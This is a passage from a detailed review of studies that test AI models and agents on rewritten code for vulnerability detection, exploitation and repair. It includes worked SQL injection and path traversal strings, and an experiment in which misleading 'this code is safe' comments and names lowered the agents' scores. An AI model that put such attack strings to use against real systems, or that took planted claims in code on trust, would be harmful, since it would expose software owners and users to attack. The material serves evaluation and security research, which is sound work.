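Three of CodeMorph's changes are meant to make code more robust, for example by adding error handlers or missing conditions, but in a security challenge a missing condition may be the vulnerability. A rewriting model may also remove the flaw without being asked, as in some of the translations that Chang and colleagues examined. Three voting models could easily approve the result if they compare only its ordinary behaviour.

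Language models probably produce more varied rewrites than conventional tools. Given the same instruction to move a condition into a new function, CodeMorph's model organized the result differently for each of three pieces of code. Rao and colleagues argue that conventional tools cannot adapt in this way because they follow preset patterns, but they give only examples and no comparison with a tool's output. Their measurements also suggest limits to the model's variety. The finished programs in Java, Python and C/C++ still had an average similarity score of about 0.6, against a target of 0.2. The score combines textual differences with a plagiarism detector's result, and 1 means identical.

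In *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches to make Defects4J-Trans from 438 known bugs in Java programs. A conventional tool restructured the code through its syntax tree, and a small language model, StarCoder2-3B, supplied only the new variable names, so the names could sound natural without the model changing the program's logic. Li and colleagues still inspected the programs by hand, as well as compiling them and running the existing tests.

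A rewriting tool's structural changes can be repetitive. One turns every condition into a double negative, and another inserts branches that begin with `if (false)`. Keeping the program's behavior the same can also require extra code. In Java, a `switch` statement chooses among several cases, and execution can continue from one case into the next. To replace it with a series of `if` statements, the tool had to add variables that record whether execution should continue or stop.

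A rule-based tool needs a programmer to work out each rule and its exceptions in advance, and many rules do not carry over to another programming language. Fourteen of RustMizan's rules use features specific to Rust. Once the rules are sound, though, generating new versions takes almost no work, which is useful because published versions may end up in training data. RustMizan's developers publish only the original programs and let users generate the rest. A language model, by contrast, can work in a new programming language after a change of prompt, and each CodeMorph change cost about $0.20, or roughly $3 for 15 rounds. The greater burden is that somebody has to read every new program, no matter how many the model has rewritten before.

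For a small set of web challenges, it is reasonable to have a tool do the renaming and formatting, and a language model suggest names or restructure individual functions. A person can read the model's changes, and both kinds of rewrite should go through the same six checks.

### Testing equivalence and testing an exploit

A strict rewrite must behave like the original on every input, and no evaluator can try them all. Even a username field limited to exactly 20 characters, each one of the 95 printable ASCII characters, has about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible values. Passing a test suite shows that two programs behave the same on the inputs in the suite, but they may differ on others.

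Le and colleagues describe a bug in PHP's `range` function, which produces a list of values. The function crashed on certain mixtures of types. The developers' patch restored the intended handling of mixed types, while another possible patch rejected more of them. Both stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but `range(9.9, '0')` returned a list of numbers with one patch and an error with the other. Only a new test written by the PHP developers revealed the difference.

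An evaluator can test further by sending thousands of generated requests to both the original and the rewritten program, including requests with quotation marks, comment signs and fragments of known attacks, and comparing the responses using the rename map. This would probably catch the version of the login page with its two comparisons swapped, because it treats `admin' --` differently from the original. A single difference proves that the programs are not equivalent, but agreement on every request only makes equivalence more likely.

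No automatic procedure can decide for all programs whether a rewrite is equivalent to the original. Given any program Q, we can make a copy of the login page that runs Q before each response and discards the result. The copy is equivalent to the original only if Q eventually finishes, so a procedure that could always decide equivalence could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible in general. Proofs are still possible for particular kinds of change. A renaming rule proved correct under stated conditions is correct for every program that meets them, and RustMizan's developers have this kind of guarantee in mind.

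For a class-preserving rewrite, an equivalence test asks for the wrong result. When an editor moves the injection from the login page to the product search, the two programs are supposed to respond differently. The evaluator needs an exploit test instead, run with the new solution. If P′ is the rewritten program and P′ₚ its patched copy, the test looks for a sequence of requests x such that

P′(x) contains the flag and P′ₚ(x) does not.

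One working exploit is enough to prove that a rewritten challenge is solvable, whereas one example can't prove that the rewrite is equivalent to the original. Suppose a customer logs in and searches for `' UNION SELECT code FROM vouchers --`. The vulnerable search page returns the flag, while the patched copy treats the same text as an ordinary search term and finds no matching product. If the patch changes only how the query handles its input, the difference between the two results also shows that this solution depends on SQL injection. The ordinary tests and the search for unintended solutions are still necessary, because another page might reveal the same voucher, but none of these checks measures the challenge's difficulty.

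## Vulnerability detection on rewritten code

Vulnerability detection usually requires only an answer about the code, not the working attack needed to solve a CTF challenge. Researchers were using rewritten code to test detection models before anyone tested CTF agents this way, so there is more evidence about detection, though much of it concerns models far smaller than today's.

### Four questions about one program

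A detection benchmark can require up to four answers about a program: whether it is vulnerable, which class the weakness belongs to, which function contains it, and which lines it is on. For the original login page, the correct answers are yes, SQL injection, `login`, and lines 12 and 13.

The simplest score for the first question is accuracy, the share of correct answers, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of C and C++ functions of which only 3.6% are vulnerable, so a model that called every function safe would be 96% accurate. ChatGPT came close to doing that when given no examples, scoring 97.7% on a sample without correctly identifying any vulnerable functions.

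The F1 score avoids this problem by combining two measures. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model reported:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model names lines 12, 14 and 15 of the login page. Only one of the three is in the label, so precision is 1/3. The label has two lines, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4, or 40%. Line 14 counts as an error because the label does not include it, although it runs the unsafe query and a human reader might accept it.

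Benchmarks often pool the counts from all programs before calculating F1. If the same model also reports two lines in a patched copy of the page, which has no vulnerable lines, only one of its five reported lines is correct, so precision falls to 1/5 and F1 to 29%.

### Classifiers trained on labelled functions

Before general-purpose chat models, the usual detector was a small language model trained on thousands of labelled functions. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six of these, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. Its main dataset, CodeXGLUE, has 26,400 C functions from the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. A second dataset, VulDeePecker, contains shorter pieces of C and C++ code.

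They wrote 11 rewrites:

| Kind | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Renaming | Give the parameters random names; rename the function |
| Reordering | Change the order of the parameters; move the function's code into a separate function |
| Insertion | Add code that never runs; add a comment; add white space; add a new function and call it; add code from the training set as a comment |
| Removal | Delete all comments |
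| Random choice | Apply one of the other ten to each function |

Risse and Böhme call a change semantics-preserving if the function's label stays correct, which is a weaker condition than a strict rewrite must meet. For example, reordering a function's parameters changes its behavior for every caller that still uses the old order, but the flaw inside the function remains.

Renaming, adding white space and removing comments each lowered the models' accuracy on CodeXGLUE by about one percentage point or less. Reordering parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding a function and a call to it lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points. Pasting in labelled code from the training set as a comment, which does not affect execution, lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

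One common remedy is to rewrite some of the training data too, so that the model learns to ignore the change. The first of the paper's two algorithms tests whether this works for changes in general or only for the one used in training. For each rewrite, it tests a normally trained model on rewritten functions. It then trains a new model on functions with that rewrite, and tests it on functions with the same rewrite and on functions with each of the others. The averages below are changes in percentage points, relative to a normally trained model on the original test set:

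| Training data | Test data | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rewritten | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Rewritten | Same rewrite | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten | Different rewrite | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on a rewrite recovered most of the score lost to that rewrite, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when the models were tested on a different one. The models had adapted to that one rewrite and were still relying on surface features. Training on a random mixture of rewrites that excluded the tested one did better, though it did not restore the full score. Some rewrites resemble each other, such as the ones that add comments, so the tested rewrite was often not entirely new to the model.

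The second algorithm tests whether a model can detect that a flaw has been fixed. Risse and Böhme paired each of 13,100 vulnerable functions with its developers' later patched version. The six models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set but only 43.4% on the pairs. A model that gave the same answer for both halves of every pair would score 50%, so the average model must have got both halves wrong more often than it got both right. Training on pairs raised the score on pairs to 59.8%, but those models scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test set.

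In any test on behaviour-preserving rewrites, a model that labels all code vulnerable gives the same answer before and after every rewrite, so it looks perfectly robust. Consistent answers are good evidence of understanding only if the model can also distinguish vulnerable code from patched code.

The labels are unreliable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 CodeXGLUE functions labeled "vulnerable" and confirmed a vulnerability in 68. They found none in 23 and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. They expect such errors to affect absolute scores more than the differences in score between original and rewritten code, which is reasonable because both versions carry the same label.

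### When researchers renamed every variable

Ni and colleagues renamed more thoroughly, replacing all parameters and local variables with `VAR0`, `VAR1` and so on. They also tried three smaller changes: deleting all comments, inserting comments, and inserting one line of irrelevant code. They tested three detectors that convert a function into a graph of its structure (Devign, ReVeal and IVDetect), two that read it as text (LineVul and SVulD), and ChatGPT in a GPT-3.5 version. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

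| Model | Original | Comments deleted | Comments inserted | Code inserted | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| ReVeal | 12.5 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| IVDetect | 14.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| LineVul | 19.5 | 19.6 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| SVulD | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| ChatGPT | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 6.6 |

The paper concludes that renaming disturbed the models most overall, but the margin is small. Averaged over the six models, F1 fell by 26% of its original value after renaming and by 25% after comment insertion. Without IVDetect, comment insertion would have caused the largest average drop. SVulD improved after renaming, and ChatGPT's changes are within the sampling error the paper gives for its original score.

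Devign, a graph-based detector, lost about 39% of its score under each of the four changes, including the one that only deleted comments. Graphs of a program's structure normally include little or no information from comments, so the deletion itself is hard to accept as the explanation. A difference in how the researchers processed the original and rewritten test sets could produce the same pattern, though they do not discuss one.

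All the original scores are below 20%, so these detectors were already poor at the task. The comparison shows that their answers were unstable, but it provides little evidence about models that can usually find the flaw.

### Removing irrelevant code before detection

Some newer detectors discard much of the code before a model judges it. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) converts a program into a code property graph, which combines its syntax tree with the order in which statements run and the way values pass between them. A language model with 32 billion parameters writes queries that search this graph for risky paths, such as one from an input's length to a function that writes that many bytes.

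The system then adds the variables that appear on the path and any code that affects them. The result is a slice, a short extract of the program. Slicing reduced one 85-line function with a buffer overflow to 18 lines. Across the datasets, it removed between 68% and 91% of the code. A second language model classifies the slice as vulnerable or safe.

Lekssays and colleagues report that the system detects flaws about as well after syntactic changes that preserve behaviour. Comments and unused functions don't affect the risky path, so they should drop out before the second model sees the code. New variable names remain in the slice, as would inserted code that handles the same variables, so the design should help less with those changes.

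The paper cites Risse and Böhme's work as evidence that renaming functions or parameters causes large drops in performance. In those experiments, however, renaming had almost no effect, and the large drops came from insertions and reordering. Slicing can remove some insertions, so the approach still addresses a weakness of the earlier detectors.

### Agents on rewritten Rust programs

An agent can search a program, compile it and run small experiments before it answers. *RUSTMIZAN* tested GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents with a command shell and the Rust compiler. Each agent had to answer all four detection questions in a file of a fixed format. Of the benchmark's 173 program versions, 95 are vulnerable and 78 are patched. The results on the original code, in percent, were:

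| Model | Vulnerable or not, accuracy | Class, F1 | Function, F1 | Line, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7 | 17.0 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 64.2 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.1 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 20.2 |

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 55%, and Gemini and Qwen barely beat that, though the paper describes the accuracy figures as well above chance. The two models' scores are low partly because about one in ten of their runs produced no readable answer file and scored zero.

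All four agents found the vulnerable lines more easily when they had less code to search. Claude's line F1 rose from 17.9% on whole packages to 39.4% on versions reduced to the vulnerable function and the code it needs to compile, and Qwen's rose from 10.7% to 37.2%.

The researchers then made three rewritten sets. The neutral set reformats the code, converts loops, swaps the branches of conditions, inserts bland comments and helper functions, and gives functions and variables names such as `fn_1_abc123`. The misleading set adds comments claiming that the code is safe, names such as `safe_fn_1` and `checked_var_1`, and unused functions that appear to perform safety checks. The third set uses features specific to Rust, for example by wrapping a value in a container and immediately taking it out again. Line F1 changed as follows:

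| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading | Rust-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | 25.2 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Mean change | | −0.5 | −5.6 | −0.7 |

*RUSTMIZAN* cites the small effect of the neutral changes as evidence that contamination had not raised the overall scores, along with a separate experiment on models deliberately trained on the answers. But the mean change of −0.5 points combines a rise of 5.0 points for Qwen with falls of 1.1 to 3.5 points for the other three models, which lost 2.3 points on average. With only 42 vulnerabilities in the benchmark, rises or falls of this size could be due to chance.

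The misleading set lowered every model's score, by a mean of 5.6 points, or about 27% of the original mean. Claude accounts for nearly half of that drop. A comment declaring the code safe does not change what the code does, so the agents gave weight to a claim they should have checked.

The placement of the edits complicates both results. The tool deletes all the original comments, inserts its own around the vulnerable lines, and renames functions and variables only within ten lines of a vulnerable line. The comments in the rewritten code therefore show where the flaw is. An agent that noticed this could do better on the rewritten code than on the original, which might hide some of the difficulty that the neutral changes added. The misleading comments are in the same places, though, and all four agents did worse with them, so any advantage from the placement was too small to offset their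 effect.

### Changes copied from real software projects

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops on a harder task. It uses CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the benchmark's hardest setting, an agent receives a project's code without a description of the flaw. To get credit, it must produce an input file that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one; identifying the vulnerable line is not enough.

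The idea for the experiment came from the projects' histories. The researchers took versions in which GPT-5.6 Sol had found a flaw and ran the agent again on slightly earlier and later versions that also contained it. The agent often missed it. In Mongoose, a networking library, the programmers had moved the code that copies and sends data into its own function, which put two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the version before this change, but in the version after, it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

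To make such changes systematically, Zhu and colleagues had a language model describe the edits in about 2,000 changes to C and C++ programs, taken from a public collection. They grouped the descriptions into 48 types and selected the 21 most frequent. The model then applied each type to the CyberGym projects without access to the locations of the vulnerabilities.

| Family | Types | Examples | Mean relative fall in success |
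|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 11 | Move repeated code into a shared function; replace branches with a lookup table | 38.0% |
| Robustness | 6 | Check a function's return value; replace a fixed-size buffer with a container | 36.0% |
| Performance | 4 | Move an unchanging calculation out of a loop; run a loop in parallel | 31.8% |

The researchers tested six agents, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Each agent normally made three attempts at a task, with a budget of $2 or 100 steps per attempt.

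| Model | Harness | Success on original code | Mean relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 63.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 53.3% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 26.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 16.7% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 10.0% | 38.0% |

Across all six, mean success fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Some changes helped particular agents. Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success from 16.7% to 26.7% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.3% to 30.0%.

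Combining changes lowered success further. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was between 33.3% and 36.7% with each of three types of change alone, and 20.0% with all three together. The number of altered lines mattered much less than the type of change. One of the most damaging types altered a median of 368 lines, while another type, which renames things but keeps the old names as aliases, altered 7,215 and lowered success less on average.

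### Did the vulnerabilities survive?

Several of these types of rewrite could fix the vulnerability. A container that grows when necessary can prevent a buffer overflow, and a check before a memory operation can stop the program from reaching the flaw. Zhu and colleagues therefore rebuilt each rewritten project, ran its own tests, and replayed the input known to crash the original. If any of these checks failed, the rewriting model received the error and tried again.

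Replaying the known attack showed that each task still had at least one solution, but not that it had as many as before. Suppose hundreds of inputs could trigger the original crash, and a new check blocks all but a few. If the known input still works, the project passes, but an agent now has far fewer inputs that would solve the task.

The results give some reason to suspect this. The largest mean relative fall, 62.7%, followed a change that makes C++ programs release memory automatically, and the second largest, 57.9%, followed the replacement of fixed buffers with containers. Both changes affect how a program handles memory, where most of these flaws lie. But lost solutions cannot explain all the falls. The third largest, 55.7%, came from moving code shared by several classes into a common parent class, which has no obvious effect on memory safety.

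Some of these edits are at most class-preserving under the definitions used for CTF challenges. For example, supplying a default for a missing input deliberately changes what the program does. The researchers acknowledge that their tests establish equivalence only on the inputs tried, and they leave stronger guarantees to future work.

### Renaming, budget and the choice of tasks

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol six conventional rewrites:

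| Rewrite | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformat the code | 66.7% |
| Replace `if` and `else` with `switch` | 65.0% |
| Remove comments | 58.3% |
| Insert code that never runs | 53.3% |
| Replace loops with functions that call themselves | 31.6% |
| Rename identifiers | 23.3% |

Renaming alone reduced the agent's performance more than any of the 21 natural changes did. In Honarvar and colleagues' CTF experiment, renaming reduced agents' performance by less than one percentage point. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of names, since Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect to confusing ones. Program size may also matter, because an agent can read a short script from beginning to end but depends on names to decide which files to open in a large project.

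An agent can also reverse a renaming more easily than a restructuring. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the code to make the flaw easier to find, then searched for it. When the prompt described how the code had been changed, rewriting it first recovered 25.9 percentage points on the conventional rewrites tested but only 3.5 on the natural ones.

Raising the budget per task helped somewhat. On the original code, success stopped rising at $2 per task. On code rewritten with a selection of six natural changes, success kept rising up to $4 and levelled off at about 42%, still about 20 points below the original. Extra reasoning helped little, and success on the rewritten projects never exceeded 33.2% at the normal budget.

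In six tasks examined more closely, only 20% of the failed runs had exhausted their budget. In the other 80%, the agent stopped after producing an input that did not trigger the flaw. By contrast, nearly all of the CTF agents' failures in the Evolve-CTF experiment came from the token limit.

The task selection may exaggerate the fall, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, at a higher reasoning setting and within 20 minutes. If each version of a project has incidental features that make its flaw easier or harder for an agent to find, this selection favours projects whose original version was unusually easy. Almost any edit would then make the flaws harder to find on average, even an edit that doesn't generally affect difficulty. The comparison of neighbouring versions has the same problem, because it also started from versions on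 which the agent had succeeded.

One of the paper's tests fits this explanation. The researchers reversed four of the changes and tested the reversals on four tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 50.0% of the time. All four changes lowered success in both directions. For example, moving repeated code into shared functions lowered it to 41.7%, and doing the opposite lowered it to 8.3%. The paper concludes that the edit matters more than its direction, but an unusually easy starting point would produce the same pattern. Testing tasks chosen without regard to the agent's success would help distinguish between these explanations.

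The number of tasks is also unclear. The paper describes a selection of 186, but its measurements of the rewritten code cover only 17 or 18 samples per type of change. Success rates such as 63.3% and 16.7% are consistent with a few dozen runs. If the experiment was that small, a single task could move a rate by several points, which makes the ranking of the 21 types uncertain. The overall fall in success rates is better supported because it appears in all six combinations, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed over nine repeated runs.

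### Why the two agent studies disagree

Neutral changes lowered line F1 on the Rust benchmark by about 2% of its original value, while natural changes lowered success on CyberGym by more than a third. These results don't contradict each other because the two studies differ in so many ways.

To name a vulnerable line, an agent has to recognize suspicious code, but to crash the program it also has to work out how an input reaches that code and what values the input must contain at each step. Moving a call to another file leaves the suspicious line as visible as before but adds a step to the path the agent must trace. A mistake anywhere on that path makes the crash attempt fail, whereas an agent that finds only some of the labelled lines still gets part of the F1 score.

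The rewrites differ just as much. The Rust tool makes small, rule-based changes and renames only near the flaw, using meaningless names. The natural changes typically altered hundreds or thousands of lines, and some altered behaviour. But the amount of restructuring cannot be the only reason, because renaming alone had such a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Rust scores started low, which limits how far they could fall, but the results with misleading comments and names show that there was room for a drop of more than five points. *RUSTMIZAN* kept its vulnerabilities whether or not a model could find them, so it avoids the selection effect that may inflate the drops on CyberGym. However, its edits may have helped agents by marking where to look.

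The models, harnesses and programming languages also differed. Asking the CyberGym agents to name the vulnerable lines as well as produce a crash would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in tasks. If they still found the lines in the rewritten projects but could no longer reach them with an input, the two results would be compatible.

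## Vulnerability repair on rewritten code

In a repair test, a model receives vulnerable code and must return a corrected version. The developers' repair of a known vulnerability is usually public, so the model may have been trained on the lines it has to write. Researchers rewrite the code to make those lines harder to recall, but first they need a way to decide whether a repair works.

### How researchers score a repair

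An evaluator inserts the model's patch into the program and compiles it. The evaluator then runs the ordinary tests to check whether the patch broke anything, and an exploit test that repeats the known attack, which must now fail. Researchers call a patch plausible if it compiles and passes both kinds of test. In some studies, a person also reads each plausible patch and judges whether it is correct.

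Many patches fail to compile. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*, tested 13 repair systems on Java programs. The share of patches that compiled ranged from 6.4% to 79.7%. In one program, a model's patch reduced the value `t` two lines below its declaration as `final`, a keyword that forbids any change to it.

A plausible patch can still be wrong. Suppose a model repairs the login page by adding two lines after the ones that read the form fields:

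```python
if "--" in username:
    return "Invalid login", 401
```

Ordinary logins work as before, and the exploit test, which sends `' OR 1=1 --` as the username, gets "Invalid login". But the page still joins user input into the query. An attacker can enter `admin` as the username and `' OR '1'='1` as the password, which produces:

```sql
SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = 'admin' AND password = '' OR '1'='1'
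```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition is true for every row and the page returns the flag. The patch blocks one attack string but leaves the weakness in place. It also locks out any real user with two hyphens in their name.

Wrong patches that pass the tests are common. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Codex produced a patch that passed the tests for an average of 15.5 of 50 vulnerabilities, but a correct patch for only 10.2. Together, the 13 systems produced 100.5 repairs that passed the tests and 52.2 correct ones, so a score based on tests alone would have been almost twice as high.

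The researchers counted a patch as correct if it behaved the same as the developers' own repair, though they acknowledge that the developers may have made mistakes too. Reading patches is also slow, so Le and colleagues use tests that the developers wrote for their repairs, like the one that distinguished the two PHP patches. They found that newer models were better at stopping the known attack but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. However, these tests can reject a sound repair that makes a different design choice.

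### VJBench-trans: 50 vulnerabilities in four forms

Wu and colleagues took 35 vulnerabilities from an existing collection, Vul4J, and 15 from VJBench, which they made themselves. The 50 vulnerabilities come from real Java projects and include path traversal, cross-site scripting and exposure of sensitive information. The developers had repaired each one by changing a single continuous block of lines.

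The researchers worried that Codex had already seen these repairs, because its unpublished training data included a large amount of code from GitHub. (This Codex is an OpenAI model from 2022, much older than the one in the reverse-engineering tests.) They therefore made three rewritten versions of each program, 150 in all, and named the set VJBench-trans:

- In the first version, they replaced the names in the vulnerable function with synonyms throughout the project. A program suggested the synonyms, and the researchers adjusted them to suit the code.
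- In the second, they restructured the function by hand. They swapped the branches of conditions, converted loops, split or merged chains of function calls, and reordered statements that did not affect each other.
- In the third, they did both.

They ran the original tests on the restructured code and confirmed that an equivalent repair still passed. A search of GitHub and Google found no public copy of any rewritten function.

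One of the vulnerabilities, Halo-1, is a path traversal flaw. The program checks that a requested file is inside a permitted folder:

```java
// original
if (pathToCheck.startsWith(parentPath.normalize())) { ... }

// renamed and restructured
Path normalizedBasePath = basePath.normalize();
if (!examinePath.startsWith(normalizedBasePath)) { ... }
```

Java's `normalize()` resolves any `..` in a path. The program applies it to the permitted folder but not to the requested path. If the permitted folder is `/data/uploads`, a request for `/data/uploads/../keys.txt` passes the check because it begins with that folder, but it leads to `/data/keys.txt`. The correct repair is to apply `normalize()` to the requested path.

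Codex and the fine-tuned CodeGen and InCoder models repaired the original code, but only Codex repaired the version that was both renamed and restructured.

The experiment compared five language models as released, further-trained (fine-tuned) versions of four of them, and four specialized repair tools. The fine-tuned models had learned from 143,666 pairs of faulty and repaired code. Every system was told exactly which lines to replace and made ten patches for each vulnerability. Codex's answers vary, so the researchers ran it 25 times and averaged the results. The numbers of correctly repaired vulnerabilities, out of 50, were:

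| System | Original | Renamed | Restructured | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10.2 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| InCoder, fine-tuned | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| CodeGen, fine-tuned | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| PLBART, fine-tuned | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The same four as released, total | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Four repair tools, total | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| All 13, total | 52.2 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 27.7 |

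Renaming reduced the total number of repairs across all systems by 39%, restructuring by 23%, and the two together by 47%. Most systems repaired so few vulnerabilities that their individual results changed by only one or two cases. Codex's margin of error, 0.3 or 0.4, covers only the variation between its runs. A different set of 50 vulnerabilities could give a noticeably different result.

Codex lost 21% of its repairs after renaming, almost none after restructuring and 15% after both. Wu and colleagues conclude that Codex can repair vulnerabilities it has not seen. The result only partly supports this conclusion, because a model that recognizes a rewritten program can adapt a memorized repair. In Halo-1, the key part of the repair is a call to `normalize()`, which is part of Java and keeps its name in every version of the program.

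Restructuring can also make a flaw easier to repair. In Vul4J-30, the program needs to remove spaces from the ends of a value before checking it. The value was originally in the middle of a long condition, and none of the 13 systems repaired the flaw. Restructuring moved the value to its own line, and all four fine-tuned models then succeeded. PLBART's total stayed at four despite this new repair, so it must have lost at least one other.

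### Repair without the vulnerable line

Repair is much easier for a model that is told exactly which lines to replace. In *LLMSecCode*, Rydén, Schiller and colleagues (2024) withheld this information because they thought a model would often lack it in practice. They could still use 46 of the 50 vulnerabilities, and took the original and fully rewritten versions of each, for 92 samples. The prompt contained the code and asked the model to remove any bug or vulnerability.

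Rydén and colleagues tested nine openly available models, including versions of Llama, CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder, with one attempt per sample. All the models had low pass rates. They combined the original and rewritten samples into a single score, so their results do not show whether rewriting made any difference. Even separate scores might have shown little, because if a model repairs few of the original samples, its score cannot fall much on the rewritten ones.

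Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, plan an experiment to test how far giving a model the exact location of a vulnerability helps it recall a repair. The paper contains no results beyond one illustration. They suspect that earlier scores depended on memorized repairs, exact locations, and prompts that replace the faulty lines with a gap for the model to fill. Memorized lines are most useful in this kind of task. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, every language model tested as released except InCoder did better when the prompt left out the faulty lines, which fits this suspicion but does not prove it.

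The plan uses four prompts: the vulnerable function alone, with the vulnerable lines marked, with a description of the flaw, and with both. The researchers then move the mark two, four or eight lines up or down, so that it points to the wrong place. They expect a model that relies on memory to do equally well however far the mark moves, and a model that depends on the marked location to do worse as the mark moves further from the flaw.

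Camporese and Massacci plan to use equivalence tests, which check whether the difference between two conditions falls within a margin set in advance. Drug regulators use these tests to compare generic and branded medicines. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that two conditions give equal results, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that there was too little data. With only 50 to 100 vulnerabilities available, the equivalence tests may be inconclusive.

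The example is a nine-line function that treats every item in a list as a number without checking that it is one. GPT-3.5 produced the developers' repair even when the flaw was marked four lines too high, on a line containing only a bracket. When the flaw was marked two lines too low, on the `return` statement, the model blamed that statement and produced a wrong patch. The researchers ask how the first result could be likely without memorization. But the function is short and the unchecked conversion is easy to see, so the model may have found the flaw by reading the code.

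The same objection applies to the whole design. A capable model can ignore a misplaced mark because it understands the function, and it would then score like a model that remembered the repair. The rewritten programs could help distinguish the two. If moving the mark made no difference on the original code but hurt the model's scores on rewritten code, the model would more likely have remembered the repair.

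But Camporese and Massacci also expect memorized repairs to survive when the names in a program are translated into another language, because models translate well. If so, a model that memorized repairs could score equally well on original and renamed code, whereas Wu and colleagues treated Codex's small drop as evidence against memorization. An evaluator would need evidence other than the scores to choose between these readings.

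### General bug repair: Defects4J-Trans

Experiments on repairing ordinary bugs have used larger collections of bugs. Their results are only indirect evidence about vulnerability repair, because ordinary bugs don't involve an attacker and the scoring doesn't include an exploit test.

Li and colleagues tested 11 openly available models, with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, on Defects4J-Trans and on the original bugs. Each model made 200 attempts at every bug. The average number of bugs correctly repaired fell by 49.48%, from 78.27 on the original code to 39.55 on the rewritten code. The number with a plausible patch fell by 42.90%. The 49.48% fall is an average, though it is sometimes described as the maximum, and individual models lost between 38.32% and 67.39% of their correct repairs.

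The paper gives the size of the set as 438 bugs, but later papers give 483. *CausalRepair* (2026) counts 255 bugs from one version of Defects4J and 228 from another, which add up to 483, so 438 is probably a mistake. The percentage drops do not depend on the size of the set.

Each rewritten program combined all the changes, from new variable names to inserted branches and double negatives, so the results don't show which change lowered the models' scores. In many patches, the models repeatedly edited the inserted code or the double negatives and left the actual bug alone. This suggests that the added clutter distracted them, which would lower their scores even if they had never seen the original programs.

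Li and colleagues then gave four of the models extra help with the rewritten bugs. The average number of correct repairs rose from 32.00 to 48.75 when the prompt marked the faulty lines, to 58.00 when it included a failing test, and to 67.75 when it included the bug report. The same models had averaged 75 on the original code without this help. The paper concludes that better prompts alone cannot make up the loss. However, a fair comparison would give the models the same help on the original code, which the researchers did not test.

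They also compared small and large versions of two models. The larger versions repaired more bugs but lost a greater share of those repairs after rewriting. For one model, the large version lost 52.13% and the small version 42.86%; for the other, the figures were 57.47% and 51.79%. The researchers attribute this to larger models having overfitted to the original dataset. But two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and the largest model in the experiment, a different one with 34 billion parameters, had the smallest fall.

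Later papers have used the set for different purposes. *CausalRepair* treats it as a less contaminated test because it was released in October 2024, after DeepSeek-V3's training data cutoff. But the original bugs had been public for years by then, so a model could still have memorized their repairs. *DynaFix* (2025) uses the set to measure how sensitive a repair system is to the way code is written. This interpretation is safer because it doesn't assume that the rewriting prevented recall.

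### One change at a time: HEJ-Robust

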